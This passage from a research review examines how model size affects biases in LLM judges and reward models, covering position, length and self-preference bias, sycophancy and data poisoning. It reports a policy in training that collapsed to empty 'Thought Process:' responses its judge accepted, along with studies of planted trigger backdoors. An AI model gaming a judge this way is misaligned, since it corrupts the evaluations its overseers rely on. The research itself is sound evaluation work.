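| Question only | 37% | 16% | 43% |
| With three examples | 56% | 24% | 3% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 41% | 58% | 47% |
| With examples and reasoning | 38% | 40% | 53% |

Accuracy fell steadily with size only when the prompt contained examples and the model answered immediately. In that setting, the 70-billion-parameter model answered "follows" almost every time. The 7-billion model did better on these pairs, but when the second sentence did follow, it was right only 59% of the time, little better than guessing. When the models reasoned before answering, the largest one went from worst to best.

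The three examples came from MultiNLI, where word overlap usually predicts the right answer. Yuan and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 with examples from the shortcut test sets. On the same three shortcuts, its accuracy was 61% with no examples, 24% with ordinary ones and 61% with examples from the test sets. GPT-4, probably a much larger model than Llama 2, scored 84.5% without examples and 87.5% with ordinary ones. A sufficiently capable model can apparently be given such examples without adopting the shortcut.

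### Why larger models infer more from examples

The likely cause is that larger models learn more from examples of any kind. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reversed the labels in the prompt, so that positive reviews were labeled negative and vice versa. A model that follows such examples should get most new reviews wrong. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3% accuracy over several tasks with correct labels and 22.5% with reversed ones. Smaller models hardly changed their answers, presumably because they relied on what they had already learned about words like "positive".

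When the researchers replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. Larger models also gained more from extra examples. A model that can learn an arbitrary rule from a few dozen examples can also learn one that the writer of the prompt never noticed. Song and colleagues offer much the same explanation in their review of research on shortcuts in prompts.

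Instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out written requests, weakened the effect of reversed labels. Accuracy fell as low as 31% in Google's PaLM models, but the instruction-tuned versions did no worse than guessing. Nearly all judges are instruction-tuned, so their understanding of a task is probably harder to override than that of the models in these early experiments.

A newer test of small models, *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), also found that they don't learn reversed labels. Their answers matched the reversed labels on about 52% of film reviews, roughly what guessing would give. The paper's reported "semantic override rate" is zero by definition, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite.

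### When the examples fit two rules

Following a planted trigger isn't obviously a mistake. If every positive example contains the trigger and no negative one does, the labels fit a trigger rule as well as a sentiment rule. Suppose a model starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the labels depend on sentiment rather than the trigger. Any number of examples that fit both rules would leave those odds unchanged. But if labels are right 95% of the time, a single negative review that contains the trigger and is labeled negative raises the odds to 171 to 1.

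A careful reader might take the trigger's position as a hint. If each of four examples had an even chance of containing the trigger, it would match the positive label in all four only one time in sixteen, so the reader could reasonably suspect that the writer had put it there for a reason. With labels like "foo" and "bar", there may be no right answer.

In Tang's experiments, however, the labels had ordinary meanings, so the model could tell what the task was. The researchers also tried prompts with eight examples, only one of which contained the trigger. Sentiment explained all eight labels and the trigger explained at most one, yet accuracy fell even further than when half the examples contained the trigger. Relying on the trigger in that case is much harder to defend as a reasonable inference.

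A judge usually has written instructions too. If the instructions are to pick the most accurate answer, but the longer answer wins in every example, a judge that picks longer answers is making a mistake. The developer can make this less likely by adding an example in which a shorter answer wins. This takes far less work than rebalancing a training set, but the developer has to notice the pattern first.

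### The order and length of answers

Many judges favor the answer shown first, or the one shown second. Order has nothing to do with quality, so researchers can measure this bias by showing each pair in both orders. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) did this with 21 judges released between April 2024 and March 2026. A judge's position bias is the difference between 50% and how often it picks the answer in a given position.

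The smallest judge, Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters, had the largest bias, at 19.2 points, which means it chose one position about 69% of the time. Developers don't publish the sizes of most of the other judges, but the cheaper model in each of these pairs is presumably smaller.

| Models | Position bias, cheaper model | Position bias, more expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | 12.5 points | 0.2 points |
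| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4 | 1.3 | 8.3 |

The Google models differ greatly, while among OpenAI's models the larger one is no better and in one case clearly worse. A judge can have an average bias near zero and still give inconsistent verdicts if it favors the first answer on some pairs and the second on others. Norman and colleagues therefore counted how often swapping the answers changed the verdict.

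The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 changed 7.7% of its verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human ratings, and 25.3% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers. The share rose from 12.7% to 38.0% for GPT-4o-mini, but fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Judges seem to rely on the order of the answers when they can't tell which is better, and a stronger judge needs to do so less often.

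Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the judges' choices and the difference in length between answers, and conclude that length bias has become much smaller. The correlation is suspiciously low if better answers tend to be longer, and may come partly from how the researchers calculated it.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) compared each verdict with the answers' actual lengths and found that most judges still preferred longer answers, though Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. Claude and GPT-4o penalized filler but preferred complete answers to truncated ones, while Gemini's Pro and Flash models both favored longer answers regardless of content. In this test, the developer seems to have mattered more than whether the model was the larger or smaller version.

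### Judges that favor their own answers

Judges often rate their own answers above those of other models. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that this preference was stronger in models that were better at recognizing their own writing. But a stronger model may prefer its own answers because they are better.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that larger judges favored their own answers much less, after accounting for quality by comparing each judge's verdicts with those of three other models. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave its own answers a win rate 41.7 percentage points higher than the three other models did. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the difference was 2.1 points.

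Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, seem to have found the opposite. They used questions with known answers and looked at cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and another model's was right. Stronger judges picked their own wrong answer more often. On a set of mathematics problems, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did so in 86% of such cases.

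The two findings are compatible because larger models are wrong less often. Suppose a small judge gets 60 of 100 questions wrong and, in half of those cases, picks its own answer over another model's correct one. A large judge gets 15 wrong and picks its own answer in 86% of those cases. The small judge then gives 30 bad verdicts and the large one about 13. The large judge is more useful overall, but less likely to detect its own mistakes.

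A judge can also choose its own bad answer because it can't tell which answer is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's losing answer with one from another model that also lost on that question. If the judge chooses the replacement just as often, it has no preference for its own. On average, this difficulty explained 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 judges on general requests.

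| Judge | Probability of backing its own worse answer | Increase over another model's losing answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The smallest judge chose almost at random. Larger judges preferred their own worse answers less often, but when they did, the choice depended more on the answer being their own. This result may overstate larger judges' self-preference, because a large model's losing answer may be only slightly worse than the winner, while the answer that replaces it may be far worse, and the method counts both simply as losses.

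### Empty answers that win credit

Judges also grade answers in reinforcement learning by comparing them with a reference answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy this way, with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the judge. During training, the policy stopped solving problems, and about 94% of its responses consisted only of the words "Thought Process:". The judge marked roughly 90% of the policy's responses as correct.

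The researchers then tested judges on ten empty responses, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in four languages. Averaged over five sets of questions, the 72-billion-parameter judge accepted these 66.8% of the time and the 7-billion-parameter judge 12.6%. The larger judge was more accurate on ordinary answers in a standard test (94.3% compared with 89.1%), so a developer choosing by accuracy would have picked the judge that accepted more empty responses.

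Acceptance didn't rise steadily with size. It was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, but that model's verdicts agreed with human ones barely more than chance would predict. Acceptance rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Llama 3 was easy to fool at both sizes tested, with acceptance rates of 76.9% at 8 billion parameters and 80.6% at 70 billion.

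Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest judges solve the problem themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. To test this, they removed the question from the prompt. The 72-billion judge's acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school mathematics, and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder problems. But it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions, so their hypothesis can't be the whole explanation.

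Fine-tuning can nearly eliminate this weakness in large models. The researchers fine-tuned models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 160,000 graded answers plus 20,000 opening sentences marked as wrong. The models then accepted the ten empty responses less than 1% of the time, even though none had appeared in the new training examples.

### Judges that reason first

Reasoning gave mixed results against empty answers. Zhao and colleagues had judges reason step by step and took the majority verdict of five attempts.

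| Judge | Accepted empty answers, immediate verdict | Accepted empty answers, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 50.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 69.4% |

Three of the four judges improved, but the one that had been hardest to fool got much worse. The larger judge in each family was still easier to fool. OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason at length, was fooled less often than GPT-4o, at an average of 6.0% compared with 14.6%. But o1 accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as a correct answer to 37.3% of the school mathematics questions.

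The evidence on whether reasoning reduces self-preference is also mixed. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges favored their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length, but Roytburg and colleagues found little sign that step-by-step reasoning helped once they controlled for uncertainty. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared three models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base. The ordinary model favored itself by 2.6 points, one reasoning model by 4.8 and another by 0.6.

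Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning in GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and five other recent models so that all the judges worked under similar conditions. GPT-5.4's position bias of 8.3 points was therefore measured without reasoning, and it may be lower when developers use the model normally as a judge.

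## When the labels themselves reward the wrong thing

A reward model can lower its loss by judging responses better when the labels are correct, and by learning to predict raters' mistakes when those mistakes are predictable. A larger model may be better at both. The evidence that larger models copy more of these mistakes is mixed. Larger language models have often agreed with users more than smaller ones have, but much of that tendency appears before preference training. The best support comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately corrupted some labels.

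### Learning when raters make mistakes

In 200 of the 1,000 answer pairs from the first section, the shorter answer is better. Suppose raters choose the longer answer in 60 of those 200. A perfect judge of quality then agrees with 94% of the labels, and a model can match more of them only by learning when raters err.

Suppose also that 75 of the exceptions are on technical topics, and that these 75 include all 60 mistakes. The table compares several rules, assuming that the models' own errors in judging quality are spread evenly over the pairs.

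| Rule | Agrees with the labels | Picks the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 86.0% | 80.0% |
| Quality, right 75% of the time | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| Quality, right 90% of the time | 85.2% | 90.0% |
| Quality, always right | 94.0% | 100.0% |
| Longer answer on technical topics, better answer elsewhere | 98.5% | 92.5% |
| Perfect prediction of the raters | 100.0% | 94.0% |

With correct labels, the model that judges quality correctly 90% of the time would have lost ten points by switching to length, but with these labels it would gain slightly. The perfect judge can also gain by matching the raters on technical topics even where they are wrong. This raises its agreement with the labels by 4.5 points and makes it pick the worse answer in 75 pairs. If the same raters label the validation data, validation accuracy also rises, so the change looks like an improvement to the developer.

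The Bradley-Terry loss gives the same incentive. Raters chose the shorter, better answer in 70% of the exceptions. A model that always recognizes the better answer but ignores the topic minimizes its loss by giving that answer a 70% chance of winning in those pairs. It then ranks every pair correctly, with an average loss of about 0.12 over all 1,000 pairs. Taking the topic into account lowers the loss to about 0.04, but the model then ranks the longer, worse answer first in the 75 technical exceptions.

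Even a small model could learn a rule as simple as this one. Other rater mistakes are harder to predict, such as missing an error in a step they can't check. A small model that misses the same error will agree with the raters without having learned anything about them. A larger model that notices the error will have a higher loss on those pairs until it learns that raters miss it. Modelling the raters therefore reduces the larger model's loss more, but could also replace its better judgement with theirs.

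Gao's experiments couldn't test this, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition. Labels from a weaker model, like human labels, can contain predictable mistakes.

### What raters and a preference model favoured

Raters may reward sycophancy, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this in 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and fitted a regression to predict the raters' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors that raters would prefer an answer, and truthfulness also helped, but no single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6%.

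The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, and a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data predicted about 72%. Either the large model learned little from the labels beyond these features, or the raters disagreed so much that there was little else to learn.

The researchers then collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It scored a convincing answer that agreed with the user higher than a plain correction 95% of the time. These corrections gave no explanation, so this result may partly reflect a preference for detail. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the model usually preferred it, but for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. The researchers had selected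 each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts with the help of a preference model, so they were unusually persuasive.

Crowd workers, who had no internet access, also preferred the explained corrections less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They weren't the user who held the misconception in the prompt, so flattery doesn't explain their choices. They apparently couldn't tell which argument was right. These mistakes are systematic label errors because they predictably become more common with harder misconceptions.

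In some of these cases, the preference model seems to have been able to identify the more truthful answer but not to have chosen it. When Sharma and colleagues began the conversation with a request for truthful answers, the same model selected more truthful ones, as we would expect if it had learned both what is true and what raters approve of. Under the usual prompt, when it chose among 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic, its choice was sycophantic for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions. A perfect judge of truth would have chosen a sycophantic answer for about 25%, because sometimes none of the answers was truthful.

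Optimizing against this preference model didn't always increase sycophancy, though. Using it to choose the best of up to 32 answers from an ordinary assistant reduced two kinds of sycophancy, but biased feedback and repetition of users' mistakes both increased during reinforcement learning.

The study tested only one size of preference model, so it can't show whether a larger one would copy more of the raters' mistakes. But in the closest comparison of sizes, by Fein and colleagues, the larger of two related reward models favored answers that agreed with a mistaken user about half as often as the smaller one did. Both models were trained on carefully curated comparisons, which may have contained few rater mistakes.

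### Agreement with users before preference training

The belief that sycophancy grows with model size comes mostly from tests of the models that write answers. In 2022, Perez and colleagues used a language model to write a large set of behavioural tests. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), they found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user seemed to prefer. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters.

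In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) extended these tests to Google's PaLM models. The questions were about politics, philosophy and research on language processing, and had no correct answers. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% as the models grew from 8 to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. One explanation they suggest is that larger models are better at working out which option matches the user's opinion.

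Raters' mistakes can't explain this trend, because neither PaLM nor its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, was trained on preference comparisons. PaLM was trained on ordinary text, and Flan-PaLM was further trained on examples of completed tasks. Instruction tuning still made the 8-billion-parameter model repeat the user's opinion 26.0% more often.

Wei and colleagues also tested Flan-PaLM on sums with absurdly wrong answers. All but the smallest model rejected these answers almost every time when the user gave no opinion. When the user said they agreed with a wrong answer, models of every size tended to agree too.

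They then fine-tuned the models on correctly labeled examples in which the user's opinion had nothing to do with whether a claim was true, leaving out claims that a model couldn't judge by itself. After that, the larger models rejected the wrong sums almost every time, whatever the user said. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, began to accept all of them, perhaps because it had never known which claims were true.

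Deferring to claims in the prompt and dropping a correct answer when the user objects seem to be two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 checkpoints from five model lines, from the end of pretraining to release. Every pretrained model already deferred to claims in the prompt. Dropping correct answers was largely absent from the pretrained models but present in every checkpoint after later training. Perez and Wei measured something much closer to deference to claims in the prompt. Dropping correct answers is more likely to be a habit learned from raters, although supervised fine-tuning could also teach it.

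Preference training can add to sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that sycophancy increased with the number of comparisons, roughly in step with how well the model learned the training objective. The model needed at least 75,000 comparisons to become as sycophantic as one trained on the full dataset, so over 70% of that dataset could be removed without reducing sycophancy. The paper concludes that the signal is spread thinly through the data and would be hard to filter out. However, a random subset has the same mix of pairs as the full dataset, so this result alone doesn't show how well a filter aimed at particular pairs would work.

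The direction of the effect also depends on the raters. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety testing, Shapira and Benade showed that preference training can increase or decrease sycophancy, depending on the bias in the raters' comparisons.

Larger models often do better in recent tests with known answers. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), every model followed users' opinions to some extent, but larger ones were more likely to keep a correct answer when the user suggested a wrong one. They weren't consistently better at abandoning their own wrong answers, and they tended to become more confident after changing an answer, even when their original answer was correct.

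*SyPS* (2026) measures how much social cues in a prompt change a model's answers. It found the smallest effect in the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. The effect varied greatly among models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so size predicted it poorly within that range.

Differences in what models know may help explain why the older and newer results differ. A larger model is more likely to know the answer to a factual question and can stick to it. A political question has no correct answer to stick to, and the larger model's better understanding of the user makes it easier to agree. But the newer models were also trained differently, partly to reduce sycophancy, so we can't attribute the whole change to the choice of questions.

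### How much training it takes to correct sycophancy

A tendency that grows with size may still be easy to remove. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, from October 2026, Jeremy Canale measures how much training a model needs to bring a given problem below a fixed target. Canale models this "burden" as

$$B(N) = aN^{\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and the constant $a$ sets the overall level. Counted in compute, the burden tends to rise with size because each training example costs more in a larger model. Canale therefore compares it with a budget that grows in proportion to $N$. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the correction takes up a shrinking share of that budget. If it is above 1, the share grows.

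Canale ran a pilot on the pretrained Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using Perez's questions. These models had no preference training either. The share of answers that matched the user's stated view rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, mostly because of political questions. Canale then trained each model to give the answer it had given when the user stated no view, until at most 55% of its answers matched the user's view.

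The estimated exponent was 0.89, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.27. At 0.89, the compute needed rises about 83-fold over this 144-fold range of sizes. The interval allows anything from about 13-fold to 550-fold, so Canale classifies the result as undetermined.

Much of the uncertainty came from the largest model. Its only planned run reached the target at the end of training, but two extra runs reached it after 128 to 256 examples. Including them lowered the exponent to 0.83 and narrowed the interval to 0.52 to 1.15, which still contains 1. The 2,000 test items also came from only 55 distinct questions.

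Models with up to 7 billion parameters needed roughly the same number of examples, and those with 14 and 32 billion needed fewer. So correcting a much stronger tendency to agree with users didn't take many more examples. The pilot gave clearer results for false answers (an exponent of −0.05) and for stated dispositions such as seeking power (0.48). Canale classifies both as cases where scale helps, although the exponents were closer to 1 among the larger models.

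The target is slightly awkward because a model could reach it by following the user on some questions and opposing the user on others. Canale didn't test the corrected models with the opposite opinion in the prompt, which would have settled this. A broader limit is that the training examples rewarded the right behaviour. The pilot therefore measures how easily models of different sizes can be trained to stop agreeing with users. It doesn't measure how faithfully they would learn to agree from raters who reward agreement.

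Canale also collected published trends for several risks. Most come from two to five model sizes within one family. The table gives some of these trends.

| Risk | Worse in larger models | Better in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | More agreement with users, in two families | Less guessing about images from the question alone |
| Truthfulness | More false answers in pretrained models | More accurate estimates of their own certainty |
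| Reward hacking | More exploitation of flawed rewards | Higher gold scores with larger reward models |
| Deception | Hidden behaviours survived safety training more often | Less deception got past a lie detector |
| Jailbreaks | Fewer examples needed in some attacks | Harder to attack after RLHF |

Canale interprets these as measurements of different quantities, so they need not contradict one another. That is surely right for some rows. For example, a larger reward model and a larger policy have opposite roles in reward hacking.

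### A corrected result about blank images

One of Canale's entries for sycophancy is out of date. It lists "visual sycophancy" as rising from 72.4% in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to 95.3% in the 72-billion-parameter version. Those figures come from early versions of *To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026). Hong and Quan have since corrected them to 25.5% and 40.1%.

Hong and Quan asked models questions about photographs, then replaced each photograph with a black image. If the model's predicted words hardly changed, they counted a language shortcut, since this suggests that the model was answering from the question alone. If the black image changed the predictions and made statements such as "The image is completely black" more probable, but the model still invented an answer, they counted visual sycophancy. This is a looser use of "sycophancy", because no user pressured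 the model.

| Model | Invented an answer | Language shortcut | Visual sycophancy | Noticed and refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 45.8% | 27.5% | 25.5% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 40.4% | 4.7% | 40.1% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 4.7% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 45.8% | 21.2% | 34.3% | 44.5% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 76.4% | 34.7% | 48.0% | 16.9% |

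The larger Qwen2.5-VL model invented answers slightly less often than the smaller one. Visual sycophancy still rose because it accounted for nearly all of the larger model's invented answers, while about 20 points of the smaller model's 45.8% were language shortcuts. When random noise replaced the black image, the rate of invented answers fell much further with size, from 67.9% to 9.4%. In Llama 3.2, however, both problems got worse with size. Hong and Quan ran the two largest models at reduced numerical precision, which may have affected the comparison.

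Qwen3-VL almost always refused at both sizes. Hong and Quan suspect a change in its later training, but they can't separate that from other differences between the generations.

The correction concerns the test for whether a model had refused. The original test compared the probability of the model's own answer with that of a standard refusal, and counted the answer as invented if it was more probable. But a model's own answer is nearly always more probable than a fixed sentence, even when that answer is itself a refusal, so the test counted 4,299 refusals as visual sycophancy.

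The mistake also got into some training data before Hong and Quan found it. They had tried to repair the 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on 3,087 pairs of answers, taken from cases that the faulty test had counted as visual sycophancy. In each pair, they marked the answer to the real photograph as better and the answer to the black image as worse. After this training, the model invented answers 99.7% of the time, up from 45.8%, but its accuracy on real photographs fell by only one point.

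Hong and Quan say that the model memorized the preferred text without learning to use the image. A simpler explanation is that it learned what the labels rewarded. By the corrected figures, about 65% of the 7-billion-parameter model's supposed visual sycophancy consisted of refusals. If the training pairs had a similar mix, most of them taught the model that refusing was wrong. Its accuracy on ordinary questions gave little indication of the problem.

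Other studies of vision models disagree about the effect of size. *Have the VLMs Lost Confidence?* (2024) compared two pairs of models, each pair trained on identical data, and found that sycophancy tended to rise with size. *SycoPhantasy* found that sycophancy tended to fall with size among newer small models, although the decline was less clear in its measure of how far they inflated their scores.

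*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) supports the view that larger Qwen2.5-VL models invent answers less often. Without extra training, the rate of answers given without evidence from the image was 45.0% at 7 billion parameters, 38.6% at 32 billion and 28.1% at 72 billion. After the same training on when to decline, the rate was about 10% at all three sizes.

### Deliberately corrupted data

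Researchers who corrupt training data on purpose know which examples are wrong, so they can measure how readily each model copies them. In 2023, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* reported that larger models were more vulnerable in some settings. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* that that evidence came from three sizes of model in one family. In one experiment, the two larger models were far more affected than the smallest, but in another the largest was the least affected.

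Bowen and colleagues tested 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 5,000 examples, a small share of which taught something undesirable. Larger models generally learned the unwanted behaviour faster. This relation with size was statistically significant for two of the three datasets after five passes through the data, but for only one after a single pass, the usual practice for reward models.

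One of the three datasets represents an accident rather than an attack, in which a developer collects news articles without noticing that they lean to one side. It is the closest of the three to a shared bias among raters. On this dataset, the effect of model size was significant only after four or five training passes. The Gemma 2 models were an exception to the general trend, since the larger ones were less affected. Bowen and colleagues suggest this may be because Gemma 2's developers trained some of the models on the outputs of larger ones, or because the smallest was unusually vulnerable.

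Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, corrupted preference data, which makes their study more relevant to reward models. They trained 22 language models with DPO. One kind of corruption made the preferred answers mention a particular company or political topic whenever a cue appeared in the prompt. Larger Qwen2.5 models were generally more affected, though not at every increase in size. The larger Yi-1.5 model was less affected than the smaller one.

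In the other kind, the researchers swapped the better and worse answers wherever the cue appeared, much as in the 1,000-pair example, but with the cue in place of technical topics. Fu and colleagues describe the overall effect of size as mixed, but their results for swapped labels are more uniform. When the cue was present, answer quality fell more for the largest model than for the smallest in all six families with more than one size, even Gemma 2. In Qwen2.5, the average loss of quality grew at every step from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and roughly doubled overall.

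The researchers measured each drop against the same model trained on clean data, so a larger model may have had more quality to lose. The drops also differed considerably between model families at similar sizes. Still, this is the most direct evidence that larger models copy predictable label errors more faithfully, and it comes from models that learned from comparisons.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found no such difference in pretraining. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a simple behaviour that appeared only after a cue. About the same number of corrupted documents was enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, so the larger models needed a far smaller share of corrupted data.

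The extra clean text could have cancelled out a larger model's advantage, whereas Bowen and colleagues used datasets of the same size for all their models. But when Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean text for their two smallest models, it made little difference. The planted behaviour may also have been simple enough for every model to learn fully, so that size could not help.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) adds a result in favour of larger models. Text promoting one product or group over another shifted pretrained models of different sizes by roughly similar amounts. After instruction tuning, about 40% of the shift remained in the 65-million-parameter model, but less than 15% remained in the 709-million and 1.3-billion-parameter models. All of these models are tiny by current standards.

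Raters' mistakes differ from planted ones in two ways. A planted cue seldom appears in the clean data, so little contradicts it, whereas raters usually label some similar pairs correctly. Raters' mistakes also tend to make up a steady share of the labels, so collecting more comparisons from the same people adds more mistakes and gives a model of any size more chances to learn them.

A learned pattern is much easier to remove if you know when it appears. Canale planted a hidden behaviour in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and then tried to train it away. When the training prompts included the cue that triggered the behaviour, 128 to 256 examples were enough at every size. Without the cue, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. Training without the cue is probably the more realistic case, since developers seldom know exactly when their raters err.

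## Better data compared with a bigger model

Better comparison data can make up for a large difference in model size. A 1.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on 26 million curated comparisons beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters, on five of seven benchmarks. But among models trained on the same curated data, larger ones still relied less on style than smaller ones. Attempts to remove one spurious feature have sometimes made another worse.

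### How Skywork curated its comparisons

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. The first stage of curation covered about a million of them, in eight rounds. Each round had four steps:

1. Human annotators checked some of the labels. They could use search engines and language models, but had to make the final decision themselves.
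2. Language models labeled more pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples.
3. The researchers trained a reward model on the machine-labeled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones.
4. For each pair that the reward model got wrong, they fetched up to eight similar pairs to label next. A pair that it got right with 90% confidence brought in only one.

The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human work. The researchers trained a separate reward model only on human-checked pairs. They kept a pair if its label agreed with that model and with either the language-model judges or the best reward model from the first stage.

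Human checking helped most when the annotators had tools. In a single-round test, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points. Labels from annotators who also had search engines, language models and notes on what a good answer needed raised it by 3.2 points. In a similar test, labels from language models alone added 0.1 points. This fits Sharma's results with crowd workers, who had no internet access.

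Adding 12 million uncurated pairs didn't improve on the researchers' starting model, while 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the earlier 70-billion-parameter one. Liu and colleagues also mention, without giving figures, that reward models tended to learn features such as text format when the data mixed opposite preferences. This makes sense because contradictory labels about substance cancel out and can leave format as the most consistent pattern.

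### Where the small model lost

The 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.2 across the seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM. The smaller model scored lower on RewardBench (90.3 compared with 95.1) and RewardBench 2 (68.3 compared with 76.5).

About three quarters of the gap on RewardBench 2 came from its section on ties, where a model should give similar scores to equally correct answers. The small model scored 48.7 on this section and INF-ORM scored 86.2. A model that scores equally correct answers very differently must be responding to something besides correctness, so this exception is relevant to spurious features. Even with curated data, scores on this section rose with model size, from 34.0 to 72.9 between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models and from 43.1 to 81.2 between the smallest and largest Llama models.

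The small model also scored lower on factuality, at 65.8 compared with 74.1. Curated comparisons can train a model to reward accuracy, but they can't easily supply all the facts it needs to identify an accurate answer.

The comparison with INF-ORM doesn't cleanly separate the effect of data from the effect of size. The small model is built on Qwen3, which is newer than INF-ORM's base, Llama 3.1. The newer base doesn't fully explain the small model's score, because Skywork's models built on Llama 3.2 averaged 72.3 with 1 billion parameters and 77.1 with 3 billion. But Liu and colleagues didn't train a 70-billion-parameter model on the curated data, because of the cost. Such a model would probably have beaten all the small ones.

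The small model also takes less computation to use than to train. One pass over 26 million pairs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model takes about as much computation as one pass over 630,000 pairs of the same length with a 70-billion-parameter model.

The curated data also helped in policy training. Policies trained with the new 4-billion-parameter reward model did better than those trained with an older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model. A Llama policy averaged 38.2 over four benchmarks with the new model and 34.4 with the older one, and a Qwen policy averaged 50.2 with the new model and 49.0 with the older one.

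### Style bias at different sizes

RM-Bench gives a rough measure of how much style misleads a reward model. The table compares accuracy on pairs where both answers have the same style with accuracy on pairs where the wrong answer is more elaborate.

| Reward model | Parameters | Matching style | Wrong answer more elaborate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork, Llama 3.1 | 8B | 74.2% | 49.3% | 24.9 |
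| Older Skywork, Gemma 2 | 27B | 71.9% | 42.1% | 29.8 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 | 70B | 80.0% | 54.0% | 26.0 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 | 0.6B | 78.0% | 54.8% | 23.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 | 1.7B | 83.4% | 59.7% | 23.7 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 | 4B | 84.7% | 67.9% | 16.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 | 8B | 85.7% | 70.1% | 15.6 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.2 | 1B | 79.9% | 57.8% | 22.1 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.2 | 3B | 84.1% | 67.8% | 16.3 |
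| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 | 8B | 95.0% | 86.5% | 8.5 |

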